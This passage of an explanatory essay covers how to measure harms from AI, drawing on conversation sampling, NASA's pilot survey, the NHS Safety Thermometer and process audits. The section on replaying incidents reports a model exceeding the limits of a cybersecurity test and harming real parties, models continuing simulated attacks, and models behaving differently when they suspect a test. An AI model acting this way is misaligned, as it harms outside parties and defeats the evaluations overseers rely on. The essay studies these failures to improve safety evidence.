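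The company can also sample risky conversations more heavily, provided it corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a rough filter marks 10,000 of a million conversations as risky, and these include 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Reviewers check all 10,000, along with a random 10,000 of the other 990,000. In the random sample they will typically find one harmful conversation, which counts as 99 because they checked one in 99. The estimate is then 900 + 99 = 999, with a typical error of about 10%, compared with about 22% for a plain random sample of 20,000. Pinterest's version of this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling.

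Reading conversations can't show whether a user later followed bad advice. The company also decides what counts as harmful, so it would be better for outsiders to draw and label the sample, as the US Inspector General's reviewers did with medical records.

### NASA's survey of pilots

Some harms leave no record to sample, but the people involved may remember them. NASA used this idea in a pilot survey called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). American pilots could already file confidential safety reports, but the number of reports depended on who chose to write one. NAOMS interviewers instead telephoned randomly chosen pilots and asked how much they had recently flown. They also asked how often events such as bird strikes and near collisions had happened in that time, so each interview provided both incident counts and exposure.

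Interviewers for NASA reached more than 20,000 airline pilots between 2001 and 2004, and about four in five of those they approached took part. In 2007 the Associated Press reported that pilots had described near collisions, runway incidents and bird strikes at least twice as often as other government records showed. NASA had refused to release the answers, partly because it feared they would damage public confidence in airlines. After a hearing in Congress, it published an edited version of them on December 31, 2007, but it never published a full analysis.

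By then the survey had ended. NASA had planned to extend it to air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and to find an organization to run it permanently. But the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, showed little interest in taking it on, and NASA stopped paying for it.

Michael Griffin, then head of NASA, told Congress that nobody had properly validated the results. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, judged the design sound but found problems with the sample that made the data hard to analyse. In a harsher review that year, a National Research Council committee found that some questions combined different kinds of event and that some answers were implausible, and it advised against using the published data to track trends.

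Some of the survey's faults distort the estimated level of risk more than the trend. Two airliners that nearly collide have at least four pilots, so several people can report the same event. Pilots may also include events from before the survey period. If these errors stay the same from year to year, they cancel out when we compare years. Implausible answers are a more serious problem, because a few pilots who claim dozens of near collisions can create an apparent trend by themselves.

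A survey isn't always necessary, because some reporting systems already capture most incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2015 estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. But a dead bird or a dented engine is hard to overlook, and most harms from AI are less obvious. Even a survey of chatbot users could find people who remember dangerous advice but would miss those who never realised it was wrong.

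### The NHS Safety Thermometer

From 2012, England tried to avoid relying on memory by having staff check all their NHS patients on one set day a month for four harms: pressure ulcers, recent falls, urinary infections in patients with catheters, and blood clots in veins. *Learning from the design and development of the NHS Safety Thermometer* explains that the designers wanted a cheap "temperature check", not a full measure of harm.

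*What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* (Power, Stewart and Brotherton, 2012) reports that in the last three months of the pilot, 6.7% of patients had a pressure ulcer, 3.2% had fallen in the previous three days, 1.5% had a catheter and were receiving treatment for a urinary infection, and about 0.9% were receiving treatment for a new clot. 88% of patients had none of the four harms.

A survey on a single day measures how many people have a condition, not how many develop it. If ten patients a day develop a pressure ulcer and each ulcer lasts 20 days, about 200 patients will have one on any given day. If better treatment heals ulcers in 10 days, only about 100 patients will have one on the day of the survey, even though just as many develop them as before.

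Staff could check every patient and still miss harms. *Assessing the accuracy of routinely collected data* (Smith, Brown and colleagues, 2015) compared the Thermometer with a more rigorous audit on the same day in October 2014. The Thermometer had caught about 48% of pressure ulcers (95% confidence interval 35% to 57%), so surveillance bias could still affect its results substantially. The same was true of its measure of blood clots, which counted only patients in treatment.

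The designers wanted hospitals to use the figures to improve, not to compare themselves with one another. *Taking the heat or taking the temperature?* (Armstrong, Brewster and colleagues, 2018), which drew on 126 interviews and visits to 19 organisations, found that many staff instead regarded the Thermometer as a way of allocating blame, partly because the NHS published the results and tied payments to the scheme. Staff also worried about the definitions, such as the rule that a pressure ulcer counted as "old" if it appeared within three days of admission and "new" if it appeared later. Maxine Power, who led the 2012 paper, co-wrote this one too, so the criticism did not come only from outsiders.

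NHS England stopped collecting the data in March 2020. A written answer to UK Parliament (2020) says the data were incomplete and that hospitals were not using them to improve safety as intended. Stopping also freed nurses' time for COVID-19. The answer adds that the same information was available from other sources and that there were no plans for a replacement.

An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by sampling conversations from randomly chosen days without warning, so that a company couldn't tighten its filters just for those days. It could also have the same outside reviewers label every company's sample. But if the results affected fines or sales, companies would still argue over the definitions.

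### When counting steps is better than counting harms

An inspector who checks whether staff carried out a protective step can need far fewer cases than one who counts harms. In 1995, Jonathan Mant and Nicholas Hicks used drug trials to estimate how many deaths hospitals could prevent by giving proven treatments to heart attack patients. They calculated that an inspector would need about 75 cases to detect an important difference between hospitals by checking treatments, compared with more than 8,000 by counting deaths.

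An example with simpler numbers shows why. Suppose 12% of heart attack patients die without a certain drug and 9% die with it. One hospital gives the drug to 80% of its patients and another gives it to 60%. Their death rates will be 9.6% and 10.2%. The number of patients needed from each hospital is:

patients needed = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For treatment, p₁ and p₂ are 0.8 and 0.6, and the answer is 79. For deaths, they are 0.096 and 0.102, and the answer is about 39,000. The drug saves only 3 of every 100 patients who receive it, so a gap of 20 percentage points in treatment becomes a gap of 0.6 points in deaths.

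The shortcut works only because trials have already shown that the drug saves lives. If the drug did nothing, the inspector would still need only 79 patients from each hospital to show that the first hospital used it more, and would wrongly conclude that its care was better.

Many AI safety steps have not been tested in such a trial. A bank may have a person review every automated loan refusal, but if the reviewers approve nearly everything the software suggests, the reviews prevent almost no wrongful refusals. Anyone citing the review as evidence of safety would first need to show that reviewers catch mistakes.

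Where a good experiment has shown that a safety step works, auditing the step can take very little work. Suppose a randomised test has shown that a filter halves harmful replies. An auditor who checks 300 random conversations and finds the filter working in all of them can be 95% confident that it covers at least 99% of conversations. This is decent evidence that users are getting the benefit, and it doesn't require finding thousands of harmful replies. But the company should repeat the randomised test after a major model upgrade.

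### Replaying the same situation

Developers and regulators can also test each new model in the same situations. The testers decide how many opportunities for harm there are, and nobody has to file a report. OpenAI's published self-harm figures come from tests of this kind.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, replayed a real incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the limits of a cybersecurity test that AISI was running, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model did so in 9 of 43 runs.

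*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI restarted the most serious run on several models. Each model started from a summary of the work so far, and software simulated the outside world. Of the seven models in the comparison, only Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack.

The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios with the same kind of temptation. Mythos 5 attempted the final, most harmful step in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. But the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

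Anthropic's improvement would be strong evidence of safer models if all the models had been equally likely to treat the scenarios as real. But Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would stay within its instructions) in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

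Suppose an old model misbehaves in 60% of runs and never treats a run as a possible test. A new model treats 90% of runs as possible tests and never misbehaves in those, but it misbehaves in 60% of the rest. Its overall rate is 6%, so it looks ten times safer. Yet in real use, where nothing suggests a test, it could be just as dangerous as the old model.

Comparing only the runs in which neither model mentions being tested helps a little. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the remaining scenarios may be easier or harder than the excluded ones.

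Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them more readily than it would real people, so the 32% figure could overstate the danger.

Replaying incidents is also biased against the model that originally failed, an effect that resembles regression to the mean. Suppose two models each fail in 5 of 100 situations, but not the same ones. If testers replay the situations in which the first model failed, it will fail in all of them, and the second may fail in none. The second model will look much safer even though the two are equally unreliable. New scenarios reduce this bias, as long as testers don't choose them because one model is known to fail there.

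Even a perfect test shows only how models behave in the situations that testers thought to include. Random samples of real conversations can show how often those situations arise and whether new models behave as well outside the test as in it.

### What each claim needs

The table gives the least evidence that would support some common claims.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| "This kind of harm can happen." | One well-investigated incident |
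| "Our safeguard is running." | A random sample of uses, checked for the safeguard |
| "We are safer because we take this step more often." | A measured rise in the step, and a good experiment showing that it reduces this harm in a similar system |
| "Harmful replies occur in 1 of 1,000 conversations." | A random sample large enough for the stated margin of error, with known labelling errors |
| "Harmful replies have become rarer." | Two such samples, labelled under the same rules and adjusted for changes in how people use the product |
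| "The new model behaves better than the old one." | The same unfamiliar tests on both models, with evidence that recognising the test does not explain the difference |
| "Our safeguard caused the fall." | A randomised or staggered introduction, with harm measured the same way in every group |
| "Our product is safer than a competitor's." | The same definition of harm, similar uses, known exposure for both products, and an outside check on the counts |
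| "Fewer people are being injured." | Injury data from a source such as hospitals or insurers, with evidence of AI's role and a measure of exposure |
| "This law prevents catastrophes." | Evidence that the law makes companies take steps they would otherwise skip, and that those steps block a known route to catastrophe; a few years without a disaster are not enough |
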